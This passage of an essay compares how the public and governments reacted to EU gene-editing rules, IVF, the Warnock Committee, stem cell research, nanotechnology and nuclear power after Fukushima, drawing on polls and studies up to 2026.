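There is little sign that the public asked for this. The process began with a court ruling that plant breeders disliked, and the Commission cited scientific progress and the competitiveness of European farming in support of its proposal. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes the member of Parliament who steered the law through as saying that farmers had long called for these tools. The farm lobby Copa and Cogeca called the vote a landmark. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that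 a coalition of 30 organisations from across the food business also welcomed it. In the late 1990s retailers and many farmers' groups had been on the other side, so the industry split that Bernauer and Meins thought so important had at least partly closed.

Opinion on GM food had not softened by 2010, the last year with comparable Eurobarometer figures, though it may have changed since. But the distinction behind the new law was already popular. Disease-resistant apples with genes from related plants had the support of 55% of people overall and of majorities in 24 EU countries, including Austria. Producers and governments seem to have led the change in the law, in a direction the public was willing to tolerate.

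That willingness has hardly been tested, because people were answering questions about a hypothetical apple, after hearing its advantages and before any campaign against it. From July 2028 shops will be able to sell food made from category 1 plants without telling customers, and an unlabelled ingredient set off the controversy in 1996. This time the crops may benefit shoppers, for example by providing wheat with less gluten, but a company that wants credit for the benefit will have to tell shoppers how it made the wheat.

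## IVF, stem cells and nanotechnology since 1978

People who predict how the public will treat a new technology often cite nuclear power or GM food, which are famous because so many people turned against them. Anyone who learns only from such cases will expect backlash too often, a mistake political scientists call selecting on the outcome. Suppose twenty technologies had a mixed reception and four of them later met a lasting backlash. A historian who studied only those four would find mixed feelings before every backlash and might take them as a sign of trouble ahead. But a new technology with a mixed reception would have only a one in five chance of a backlash.

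There is no agreed list of technologies seen as both promising and dangerous, so nobody can calculate how often they meet a public backlash. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), embryonic stem cells and nanotechnology can still help test explanations for the backlashes against nuclear reactors and GM food, because all three raised both hopes and fears but none met a lasting general backlash. If a supposed cause of those backlashes was also present in these three cases, it can't be enough on its own to start one.

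### The first IVF birth

In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. Gallup and Harris both polled Americans about IVF in early August. The Ethics Advisory Board, a panel that advised the US health department, reprinted the results in an appendix to its 1979 report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*.

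Gallup found that 93% of Americans had heard of the birth. When interviewers described the procedure and gave one argument for each side, 60% were in favour and 27% against, and 53% said they would use it themselves if they couldn't otherwise have a child. Among people who could explain how it worked, 75% were in favour. Their understanding may not explain their support, because educated people were both better at explaining IVF and more likely to favour it.

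The 1,501 women Harris interviewed were more hesitant, with 52% approving, 24% disapproving and 24% unsure. Although 85% thought IVF should be available to married couples who had no other way to have children, 63% would have prohibited it until further tests showed whether it caused birth defects, so at least 48% held both views. Their support depended on safety, like that of the Americans who would accept reactors if the government made them safe, but ordinary people could soon see for themselves whether IVF met the condition. By 2003 more than a million IVF babies had been born, according to Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*.

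Only 22% of women would have let single women with fertility problems use IVF, and half opposed federal funding for the research.

### Did familiarity bring acceptance?

The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* presents IVF as an example of how fears of a new medical technology can fade. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday, Louise* objects that this rewrites history, since the first reaction included a good deal of wonder and hope. The center campaigns against human cloning and "designer babies", so it has a reason to deny that people will get used to those too. But its account fits two 1978 polls, which found majority support for IVF when there was one IVF baby in the world. Both polls were taken after a healthy birth, so they don't show what people thought when IVF was only a prospect.

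Support for IVF grew afterwards. In Australia, the share who approved of it for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. In May 2024, 82% of Americans told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable, the newspaper Illinois Baptist reported. Familiarity may explain the growth in support, but most people already approved of IVF.

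Experience with IVF seems to have done less to ease concern about discarding embryos, the part that troubled people most. Doctors usually create more embryos than they use. In 1978, 45% of the women in the Harris survey would have let them discard the extra ones and 40% would not. In 2024, 49% of Americans accepted the destruction of unused frozen embryos. The questions and samples differ, but the issue still appears unsettled after 46 years.

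Human cloning is a harder case for the idea that people come to accept technologies as they become familiar with them. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, cloning was constantly in the news. In 2002, 77% of Americans still opposed scientific experiments in human cloning and 17% supported them, according to the Pew Research Center's *Public Makes Distinctions on Genetic Research*. In Gallup polls taken nearly every year since 2001, fewer than 20% of respondents have said that cloning humans is morally acceptable.

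A 73-year-old woman told Gallup in 2004 that she rejected cloning because "it's not natural and I can see no purpose to it." Many critics of IVF had also called it unnatural, including 47% of the women who disapproved of it in 1978, but nearly everyone could see its purpose. This fits Gaskell's finding that Europeans tolerated risky uses of gene technology when they thought them useful.

Still, people knew cloning only as an idea, while many came to know a child conceived by IVF. The cloning polls show that years of hearing about a technology aren't enough to make people accept it, but they can't show how living with it would affect their attitudes.

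### The Warnock Committee

Britain's government responded to IVF in July 1982 by appointing a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee heard from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. Two years later it made 63 recommendations. The most important were to create a public body to license fertility clinics and embryo research, and to ban keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

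The limit had a biological basis. At about 15 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. Before then, one could argue, there isn't yet a single individual to protect. The committee considered how people should treat embryos but declined to say when an embryo becomes a person. People who disagreed about personhood could still compromise on the first question. Inspectors could also check whether a limit set in days was being followed.

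Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, explained that it was useless to recommend a law that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce. Most members of her committee thought surrogacy was wrong, but they didn't propose punishing surrogate mothers, because the police would have had to pry into private lives. They proposed banning commercial surrogacy agencies, which almost everyone disliked, and Parliament did so in 1985.

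She also warned that politicians may mistake the opinions of "the committed and the fanatical" for those of a confused and fairly open-minded majority, because people who are sure of their moral views tend to speak up.

Embryo research took longer to settle. Most of the peers and members of Parliament (MPs) who spoke on the report in late 1984 firmly opposed such research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, that would have banned using embryos for anything except helping a particular woman become pregnant. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate.

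Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, describe how scientists then organised a campaign stressing that research could lead to preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), the testing of embryos for inherited diseases before one is placed in the womb. A poll in April 1985 suggested that this argument was persuasive. Only 32% supported embryo research at first, but 51% did when asked about research that would help to eliminate genetic diseases. By January 1988 the campaigners' briefing for MPs gave 5 lines to infertility treatment and 28 to preventing disability.

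In April 1990 a London team announced the first pregnancies after preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD). Five days later the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the political threat to embryo research had pushed scientists to develop PGD. Johnson himself took part in the campaign for embryo research, but the timing is consistent with their argument, since researchers had tested the principle on rabbits in 1968 and showed little interest in using it on people until 1986.

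The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990. It created a licensing authority and included the 14-day limit on embryo research. Public opinion would have allowed either a ban or a licensing system. Warnock's committee proposed a workable compromise, and scientists had six years to persuade people to accept it.

### Early rules and the Collingridge dilemma

The British law came early in the technology's development. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the trade-off between regulating early and regulating late, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change its course easily but can't foresee the harm. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive.

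The 14-day limit on embryo research shows that early rules can cause little disruption. In 1990 nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for anything like that long, so the limit stopped no existing work. It became a constraint only in 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Some scientists would now like a 28-day limit, which *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* discusses. If Parliament had waited until researchers needed the extra time, it would have had to restrict work that had been allowed.

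Britain avoided the other half of the dilemma partly because of the kind of objection it faced. People who think an embryo deserves protection already consider destroying it a harm, so they don't need to wait for evidence. Lawmakers could therefore debate the main question in 1984 almost as well as they could today. They couldn't have done that for an unfamiliar chemical whose effects on the lungs might take decades to appear. The law also combined a fixed limit with an authority that judged individual projects, and Parliament extended the list of permitted research in 2001 to cover work on stem cells.

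The Warnock Report may be harder to copy than Cave suggests in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, which calls it a pioneering model for other countries and other ethically charged science. The American Ethics Advisory Board had proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock. The US government had given no new grants for IVF research since August 1975, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*, and the board recommended that it start again. The government never acted on the advice and let the board lapse in 1980. Because its rules required the board's approval for any such grant, the ban continued by default. Private clinics carried on without federal money or a national licensing system.

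### Alabama, 2024

The United States thus never settled the legal status of embryos the way Britain had, and decades later the question reached a state court. In December 2020 a hospital patient in Mobile, Alabama, wandered into a fertility clinic's storage room, picked up some frozen embryos and dropped them. Three couples sued. On 16 February 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the embryos were children under an 1872 law on the wrongful death of minors.

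Several clinics stopped IVF treatment within days because any accident might now lead to a ruinous lawsuit. Patients partway through treatment protested at the state capitol. Donald Trump, who was running for president, urged Alabama's legislators to protect IVF. The legislature, which had a large Republican majority, passed a law shielding clinics and patients from lawsuits and prosecution over damaged embryos. The governor signed it on 6 March, 19 days after the ruling.

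Support for IVF had been broad for decades but had rarely affected how people voted. The ruling made the issue salient by threatening to take away a treatment people already relied on. Legislators could also act quickly because the new law didn't address the divisive question of whether an embryo outside the womb is a child. The compromise was much like Warnock's, but legislators reached it in under three weeks and only after treatment had stopped.

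### Stem cells and the battle over wording

In 1998 scientists at the University of Wisconsin first isolated stem cells from human embryos. These cells can develop into any tissue in the body, which raised hopes of treating Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries, but extracting them destroys the embryo. Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so the political question was whether the government could pay for work on cells that others had already extracted.

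Most Americans had no firm view on federal funding for stem cell research. When Gallup let people answer that they didn't know enough to say, in July 2001, 57% did so, while 30% were in favour and 13% against. Pollsters who left out this option got large majorities for whichever side their wording favoured. The New Atlantis (2008) notes that a coalition of research supporters claimed seven in ten Americans wanted to lift the restrictions on funding, while the Catholic bishops cited a poll in which six in ten opposed any funding.

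Questions that mentioned patients drew the most support. In *Public opinion on medical technologies derived from stem cell research*, a table from the US National Science Foundation, 70% of respondents would support using embryonic stem cells to treat their own or a relative's Parkinson's disease or spinal injury. Even cloning was acceptable to 59% when the question called it "therapeutic" and described it as a search for cures. Wording explains only part of that support, since cloning cells differs from cloning a person, but many people probably learned of the difference from the question.

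In 2004, the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet reviewed more than 150 polls on stem cell research. Ohio State News reported his conclusion under the headline *As stem cell debate heats up, public still uninformed and undecided*. He thought that opponents of funding would do best by linking the research to abortion and religion, and that the outcome would depend on "a battle to frame media coverage and campaign messages".

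People with little knowledge of stem cells could use their views on abortion as a guide. In a September 2004 survey, 53% supported the research, up from 47% a year earlier, and people's answers correlated with their views on abortion and the Bible (VCU News, 2004). Political leaders sent mixed signals at first. Nancy Reagan, whose husband had died of Alzheimer's disease that June, wanted more funding, and so did some Republican senators who opposed abortion. The signals became clearer that autumn, when the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, campaigned for the research and against President Bush's limits. In a second review, covering polls from 2002 to 2010, Nisbet and Amy Becker found that support had grown but Americans remained divided by religion and party.

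Federal policy on stem cells depended more on who was president than on public opinion. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. This gave something to both sides, though only about 20 of the lines were usable. Congress passed bills to loosen the limits in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both. President Obama lifted the restriction by executive order in March 2009, but he couldn't remove Congress's ban on funding the destruction of embryos.

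Supporters also turned to state funding, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. In 2007 two teams turned ordinary human skin cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells, which left the two sides with less to disagree about. The dispute left a lasting division between groups of Americans, but a majority never turned against the research.

### What people made of nanotechnology

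Nanotechnology means making and controlling materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, where familiar substances can behave in new ways. Silver nanoparticles, for example, kill bacteria in socks and food containers. Some researchers worried about what tiny particles might do in people's lungs or in rivers. The US government had put more than $14 billion into the field by 2011. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering warned of possible parallels with the disputes over biotechnology and nuclear power.

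Terre Satterfield and colleagues tested that expectation in 2009 by pooling 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. More than half of respondents said they knew nothing about nanotechnology. Those who thought its benefits would outweigh its risks outnumbered those who thought the opposite by three to one, according to *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009), a university press release about the study. But 44% were unsure, so even if everyone else had picked a side, a minority of about 42% would have expected more benefit and about 14% more risk.

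People were hopeful about nanotechnology even when they had never heard of it. Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield (2011), in *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication*, report that people in discussion groups relied on a general idea that new technology usually benefits society. Many of the survey answers were probably positive nonattitudes, given by people who had no real opinion on the subject.

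Some researchers thought that people would like nanotechnology more as they learned about it, because the few who already knew about it supported it most. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested this in an experiment with 1,862 Americans, published in a scientific journal the following year. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits and one on possible risks. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning more benefit relative to risk.

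Kahan and colleagues had also measured people's values. "Hierarchical individualists" respect authority and free markets, while "egalitarian communitarians" care more about equality and the common good, and tend to distrust business.

| | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

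The information didn't change the average, but it moved the two groups in opposite directions. Their scores were statistically indistinguishable without it and 0.24 points apart with it. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people interpret the same facts to suit their values. They also found that Americans who knew about nanotechnology worried less about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology can't explain. More likely, people who worry little about risk also tend to read about new technology.

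The shifts were small, at 0.16 points for each group, and they came from a single short reading. Among people who saw only the definition, the survey recorded just 11% as unsure, compared with the 44% that Satterfield and colleagues found, although more than 80% had heard little or nothing about the subject. The survey told people to skip questions if they were unsure, but it didn't list "unsure" as an answer.

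### Why the predicted revolt did not come

Drawing on this and two further experiments, Kahan and Rejeski warned in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (2009) that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM organisms, though they didn't think this was inevitable. Nanotechnology hasn't followed that path. In *Engineered nanomaterials in societal context* (2018), Harthorn described public acceptance as stable over time, though conditional.

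One possible reason is that nanotechnology has had no accident like Chernobyl. *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* (Simons, Zimmer and colleagues, 2009) argues that people saw little risk because they had no vivid and frightening picture of what could go wrong. The closest nanotechnology came to such an event was in March 2006, when around 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, and the story faded. But the lack of an accident can't be the whole explanation, because Europeans turned against GM food without one.

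Nanotechnology and GM food differed more sharply in the organised opposition they faced. The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology early on, but Greenpeace and other large groups mostly stayed in discussions with scientists and regulators. Pidgeon and colleagues report that when the press did mention risks, scientists had usually raised them. Campaigners also had no obvious product to target. GM soya was a single product in many foods, whereas nanotechnology included sunscreen, tennis rackets and computer chips, which had little in common that a shopper could boycott. But campaign groups look for issues that people will care about, so their restraint may have been a result of public indifference as well as a cause of it.

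Low public attention to nanotechnology fits Kahan's experiment well. If balanced information divides people, those who never receive any will stay undivided, and newspapers published very little about the risks. Technologies can also be accepted without being obscure. IVF was accepted even though 93% of Americans had heard of Louise Brown and the Catholic Church opposed the procedure, but it had a benefit that everyone understood. Nanotechnology offered most people no benefit as obvious, so its acceptance may have depended more on their not paying attention.

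Regulators helped keep public attention off nanotechnology by using laws they already had. American officials reviewed new nanomaterials under the existing law on toxic chemicals and treated germ-killing silver as a pesticide. The European Union added nanomaterials to its rules on chemicals, cosmetics and food, and since 2013 has required the word "nano" in the ingredient lists of cosmetics that contain them. None of this required a major parliamentary debate in which parties had to take sides. In an experiment that Pidgeon and colleagues describe, labels made people see more risk and less benefit, but shoppers can easily miss the word "nano" in the small print on a bottle of sunscreen.

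The evidence can't separate these explanations, because they would all have the same effect and each helps to produce the others. It does show that the forecasters were wrong to assume that people would hear the arguments about nanotechnology, as they had with nuclear power and GM food. The experiments tested how people would react to those arguments, but most people never heard them, so the public's calm has hardly been tested. Harthorn warns that because the public makes almost no distinction between nanomaterials, a scandal over one could damage them all.

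## Nuclear power after Fukushima, 2011 to 2026

Unlike nanotechnology, nuclear power has had several accidents that tested how firmly people accept it. By 2010, 24 years had passed since the last major one, at Chernobyl, and several governments were planning new reactors to limit climate change. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami over the sea wall of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water destroyed the diesel generators that ran the emergency cooling, three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave the area.

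The Fukushima accident was close to a natural experiment. The same news reached the whole world within hours, and almost nobody outside Japan was in danger from the radiation, whereas Chernobyl's fallout had hit some countries much harder than others. If Fukushima changed opinion or policy in one country but not in another, the reason was probably a difference between the countries themselves.

### How far support fell

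*Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) compared 42 countries using a poll of 24,556 people conducted within a month of the accident. Pollsters asked people how they viewed nuclear energy now and how they had viewed it before the earthquake, so the "before" figures depend on people's memory.

American polls show how misleading that can be. Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) reports that 57% favoured nuclear energy both a few days before the accident and a year later, when asked the same question. Yet in a 2012 survey for the Civil Society Institute, an advocacy group, 57% of Americans said they had become less supportive since the accident. Some of them may have become slightly less supportive without turning against nuclear power, but many had probably misjudged their earlier view, as Verplanken's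 Dutch respondents did after Chernobyl.

Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, avoided the problem by collecting polls taken at the time. They divided the share in favour by the share with any opinion, so a score of 0.5 means an even split. In 23 countries with polls between 1999 and 2012, the accident lowered the score by about 0.09, which would turn a narrow majority in favour into a minority of about 43%. A rougher comparison of polls just before and after each accident gives a median fall of 0.17 for Fukushima, 0.33 for Chernobyl and 0.11 for Three Mile Island. Where several polls existed for one year, they kept the one most favourable to nuclear power, so some of the changes may come from comparing polls that asked different questions.

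Researchers disagree about why some countries reacted more than others. Kim and colleagues found that support fell more in countries farther from Japan. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) reanalysed the same poll with a method better suited to comparing countries and found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan. Bauer and colleagues found no clear effect of distance once they excluded Japan from their data. Latré and colleagues also found larger falls in countries that were building reactors, perhaps because people there were already arguing about the reactors.

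In Bauer and colleagues' data, the best predictor of how strongly a country reacted to Fukushima was how strongly it had reacted to Chernobyl (a correlation of 0.84). They attribute this to "cultural memory", the stock of stories and images through which people in a country make sense of a new accident. But they had figures for only eleven countries, and anti-nuclear movements that stayed strong from 1986 to 2011 would produce the same pattern.

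### Germans interviewed before and after

*Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) is the most careful study of a single country. It uses a German panel survey that interviewed 10,089 people in both 2010 and 2011. By chance, about half of the 2011 interviews took place before the accident and half after it. The survey asked how concerned people were about protecting the environment, but it didn't ask about nuclear power.

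The share who were "very concerned" rose by 6 to 7 percentage points after the accident, from 28%. On 30 May the government announced that it would close all of Germany's reactors, and the share then fell by 8 to 9 points. By 2012 the rise had disappeared. Goebel and colleagues conclude that the announcement reassured people, since the fall was about twice as large among those whose nearest reactor was one of the oldest, which the government closed at once. After Chernobyl, when West Germany kept its reactors, concern rose by 10 to 12 points and was still high in 1989.

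But concern had started to fall about six weeks after the accident, well before the announcement. Chernobyl is also an imperfect comparison, because its fallout reached German fields and playgrounds.

Goebel and colleagues also compare Germany with Switzerland, where the share who put the environment ahead of economic growth was still 1.8 points higher in the winter after the accident than two years earlier. They treat Switzerland as a country without a comparable policy change, but the Swiss government had decided in May 2011 not to replace its reactors when they wore out. It set no closing dates, so perhaps the promise was too vague to reassure anyone. Their British survey had no question on the environment and showed only that the accident did not change how satisfied people were with their lives, which was also true in Germany and Switzerland.

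### Why Germany closed its reactors

Only three European countries, Germany, Switzerland and Italy, had changed their nuclear policies by March 2012, according to the World Energy Council's *World energy perspective* (2012). Germany's change was the most drastic. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002. In autumn 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition kept the goal of a phase-out but let the reactors run for an average of twelve more years. Three days after the accident she suspended that extension and ordered the oldest reactors shut down for three months. On 30 June 2011 parliament voted, with 513 of 600 votes, to keep them shut and to close the rest by 2022.

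Most Germans wanted a complete nuclear phase-out even before the accident. Polls cited by Goebel and colleagues put support at 62% in August 2010 and 71% three days after the accident. Merkel had extended the reactors' lives within weeks of the first poll, despite the majority for a phase-out. The accident raised support by only 9 points, but it made the issue far more salient.

The accident also came at a bad moment for Merkel's party. On 12 March, the day after the tsunami, some 60,000 people formed a human chain from an old reactor to Stuttgart, the capital of Baden-Württemberg, in a protest planned before the accident. When the state voted two weeks later, Merkel's Christian Democrats lost power there after 58 years, and the Greens won the leadership of a German state for the first time. Hockenos (2011), in *Germany's nuclear endgame*, credits the phase-out to nearly forty years of campaigning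 by the anti-nuclear movement. *The politics of phase out* (2012) notes that the expansion of renewable energy had also given many small and medium-sized firms a financial reason to support the change.

The safety evidence supported closure less clearly. An expert commission found that the same accident was virtually impossible in Germany. A second commission, on ethics, still recommended leaving nuclear power within ten years, and the government followed its advice.

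British voters who turned against nuclear power had no comparable party to vote for. Labour had started the plan for new reactors, the governing Conservatives supported it, and their Liberal Democrat coalition partners had agreed not to block it. The next general election was four years away. *Climate policies after Fukushima* describes the British debate as muted and finds essentially no change in policy. A GlobeScan poll of 23 countries, taken between July and September 2011, found that the accident had little effect on British opinion.

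Before France's 2012 presidential election, the Socialists allied themselves with the Greens, and the Socialist candidate, François Hollande, promised to cut the nuclear share of electricity from about 75% to 50% by 2025. He won, and parliament put the target into law in 2015. A later government postponed it, and parliament dropped it in 2023. Only one plant, Fessenheim, closed in the meantime. Party competition thus led to a promise in France, but closing enough reactors to keep it would have been much harder than in Germany, which got less than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power.

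In Germany, prior opinion, a strong Green party, an imminent election and a ready-made plan all favoured a nuclear phase-out, so the German case alone can't show which of them was necessary. A study of twelve democracies, *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, suggests that an accident is more likely to change policy where opponents of the existing policy mobilise intensely. That fits Germany and Britain, but it doesn't explain why people mobilised in some places and not others.

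### Votes in Italy and Switzerland

Italy had closed its reactors after the 1987 referendum, but Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to build new ones. Opponents had already secured a referendum for June 2011. After the accident the government suspended its plans, partly to avoid the referendum, but the courts let it go ahead. About 94% voted against nuclear power. The turnout of 55% matters more, because an Italian referendum counts only if at least half the electorate takes part. The same ballot asked about water privatisation and a law that protected Berlusconi from prosecution, and both issues brought out voters who might have stayed at home for the nuclear question alone.

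The Swiss voted on nuclear power twice after the accident. In November 2016, 54% rejected a Green proposal to close each reactor after 45 years. In May 2017, 58% approved an energy law that banned new reactors and let the existing ones run as long as they were safe. Together, the two votes kept existing reactors and ruled out new ones, as Sweden's vote had in 1980. But the 2017 law also subsidised renewable energy and energy saving, so not everyone who voted for it was voting against reactors.

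### Reluctant acceptance

British researchers had described a similar attitude before Fukushima. In the 2000s, the psychologist Nick Pidgeon and his colleagues used group discussions and surveys to study how people viewed nuclear power when they considered it alongside climate change. A little over half of the British public would accept new nuclear stations if they helped to limit climate change, but very few preferred them to renewable energy. The researchers called this "reluctant acceptance".

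People who reluctantly accept nuclear power put up with reactors because the alternatives look worse. Unlike risk-tolerant supporters, they don't want to see it encouraged. An accident may not change their minds, since they already took the danger into account, but cheap wind power or a less urgent climate problem might. This could be one reason Fukushima had so little effect on British opinion. Because their acceptance depends on the alternatives, support can also rise when a poll question presents nuclear power as a remedy for climate change and fall when it lists other remedies.

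*An international comparative analysis of public acceptance of nuclear energy* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2014) used "reluctantly accept" as a category in its comparison of 19 countries. A Japanese survey published in 2018 and reported by ERIA, an economic research institute for East Asia, shows how this attitude can look after a disaster. When asked to choose words that fitted nuclear power, 57.3% of respondents chose "insecure" and 1.4% chose "secure". Yet slightly more chose "necessary" (17.9%) than "unnecessary" (13.6%), though most chose neither.

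### The American polls since 1994

Since 1994 Gallup has asked Americans whether they favour or oppose nuclear energy as one source of the country's electricity.

| Year | In favour |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% |
| 2001 | 46% |
| 2009 | 59% |
| 2010 | 62% |
| 2011, just before Fukushima | 57% |
| 2012 | 57% |
| 2015 | 51% |
| 2016 | 44% |
| 2019 | 49% |
| 2023 | 55% |
| 2025 | 61% |

American public opinion of nuclear power reached its low point five years after the accident. In the days after the accident, 7 in 10 Americans told Gallup that they were more concerned about a nuclear disaster in the United States, but two weeks later a clear majority still considered American plants safe. In 2019, for the first time since the accident, more people called nuclear plants unsafe (49%) than safe (47%), according to Gallup (2019).

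In March 2026 Gallup asked different questions. A record 46% wanted the US to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019, and 25% wanted less. But 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their own area, while 45% favoured one (*Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, 2026). Local opposition was down from 63% in 2001.

People who want reactors only in other places account for less of this gap than one might expect. Among those who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, 71% would also favour a local plant, so only about 13% of the public wanted more nuclear power but didn't favour having it nearby. Most of the local opposition came from people who didn't want more nuclear power anywhere. Women were also much more likely than men to oppose a local plant (67% to 38%).

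### Why Bisconti finds more support than Gallup

Two months later, a poll by Bisconti Research, which has long-standing ties to the nuclear industry, found that 77% of Americans favoured nuclear energy. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) describes this as equal to the firm's record. The two pollsters use almost identical wording, and both asked their questions in 2025.

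| | Gallup, March 2025 | Bisconti, May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 29% | 29% |
| Somewhat favour | 32% | 43% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 22% |
| Strongly oppose | 15% | 6% |
| No opinion | 4% | 0% |

Wording therefore can't explain the 11-point gap in total support. The share strongly in favour was the same in both polls, so the gap comes from Bisconti's larger share of mild supporters. Bisconti also found far fewer strong opponents. It reports nobody without an opinion, but that could account for at most 4 points of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from how the firms choose and question respondents. Gallup telephones a random sample, while Bisconti uses an online panel of people who signed up to take surveys. Gallup also asks its question in a survey about the environment, which may make respondents think of pollution and accidents.

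Bisconti's polls are more useful for tracking changes in support for nuclear power than for measuring its level. The firm's ties to the industry are a reason to treat its figures with care, and its 2026 report includes advice on how to make people more favourable. But the firm reported a drop in support after Fukushima, from 71% in February 2011 to 62% that September, according to the press release *Americans’ Support for Nuclear Energy Solidifies, New National Survey Shows*. This was a larger drop than Gallup's yearly polls showed.

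Other polls show how much the answer options matter. In a 2024 survey of 23,796 people in 23 states, only 40% supported nuclear energy, 27% opposed it, and the remaining third took neither side, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025). In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 65% chose one of the two "somewhat" answers, and many of them might have chosen a middle option if the survey had offered one.

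Bisconti also tested how easily these people changed their minds. In 2025 the firm showed respondents a graph of how much of the time different kinds of power plant run at full output, on which nuclear plants were far ahead. The share strongly in favour rose from 29% to 44%, and the share opposed fell from 28% to 15%. In 2026 eight favourable statements without a graph raised strong support only from 30% to 33%. The firm did not present opposing arguments or check whether the changes lasted. The graph's effect therefore shows how easily many people's views can change, and an equally striking graph about costs or waste might have moved them the other way.

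### What brought support back

Gallup's analysts have long used energy prices to explain changes in Americans' support for nuclear power. Support peaked in 2010, when oil was becoming more expensive, and reached its low in early 2016, during a glut. *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy* (Riffkin, 2016) reports that Americans' worry about energy was then at its lowest in 15 years. The latest rise fits this explanation less well, because the share who worried a great deal about the supply and cost of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear power grew from about half to 61% (Gallup, *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*). The explanation also doesn't easily account for the low support in March 2001, when California was having blackouts.

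Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made energy supplies an urgent concern, especially in Europe. In the United States, the share of people who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power had already risen by 7 points between 2019 and 2021, and it rose by another 7 between 2021 and 2026. The war may have influenced Democrats more, since their support for the government encouraging nuclear power grew between 2022 and 2023 but not afterwards, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).

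Concern about the climate can't explain why Republicans became keener on nuclear power, since 71% of them would put fossil fuels ahead of wind and solar power. Many people also don't know that reactors emit very little carbon. In the 2024 survey of 23 states, 43% thought nuclear power caused moderate or high emissions, and 37% thought it caused few or none. The climate argument for nuclear power does seem to have reached committed environmentalists. *Environmentalists’ Opinions on Nuclear Energy* (Bisconti, 2026) reports that the 19% of Americans who definitely see themselves as environmentalists were much more likely than others to favour nuclear power strongly.

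Data centres for artificial intelligence have increased demand for electricity, and technology companies have promised to buy nuclear power for them. But this AI boom began after 2022, so it can have contributed only to the later part of the rise.

Time without an accident is a fairly weak explanation for changes in support, which fell between 2012 and 2016 even though there was no new reactor disaster. If fading memories were the main cause, young adults should also be the most supportive, but in Gallup (2026), 40% of people under 35 wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 51% of those aged 35 to 54.

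Party leaders may have helped support grow by not fighting over nuclear power. President Biden subsidised existing reactors and President Trump ordered faster approval of new ones, so neither gave his party's supporters a reason to oppose them. Support for more plants rose in both parties after 2020, and Gallup found a smaller gap between them on nuclear power than on any other energy source. Energy prices probably explain the earlier swings in support better than this latest one, which is more likely due to growing demand and agreement between the parties. The evidence for these two causes is mostly that they coincided with the rise in support.

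### Which countries changed course

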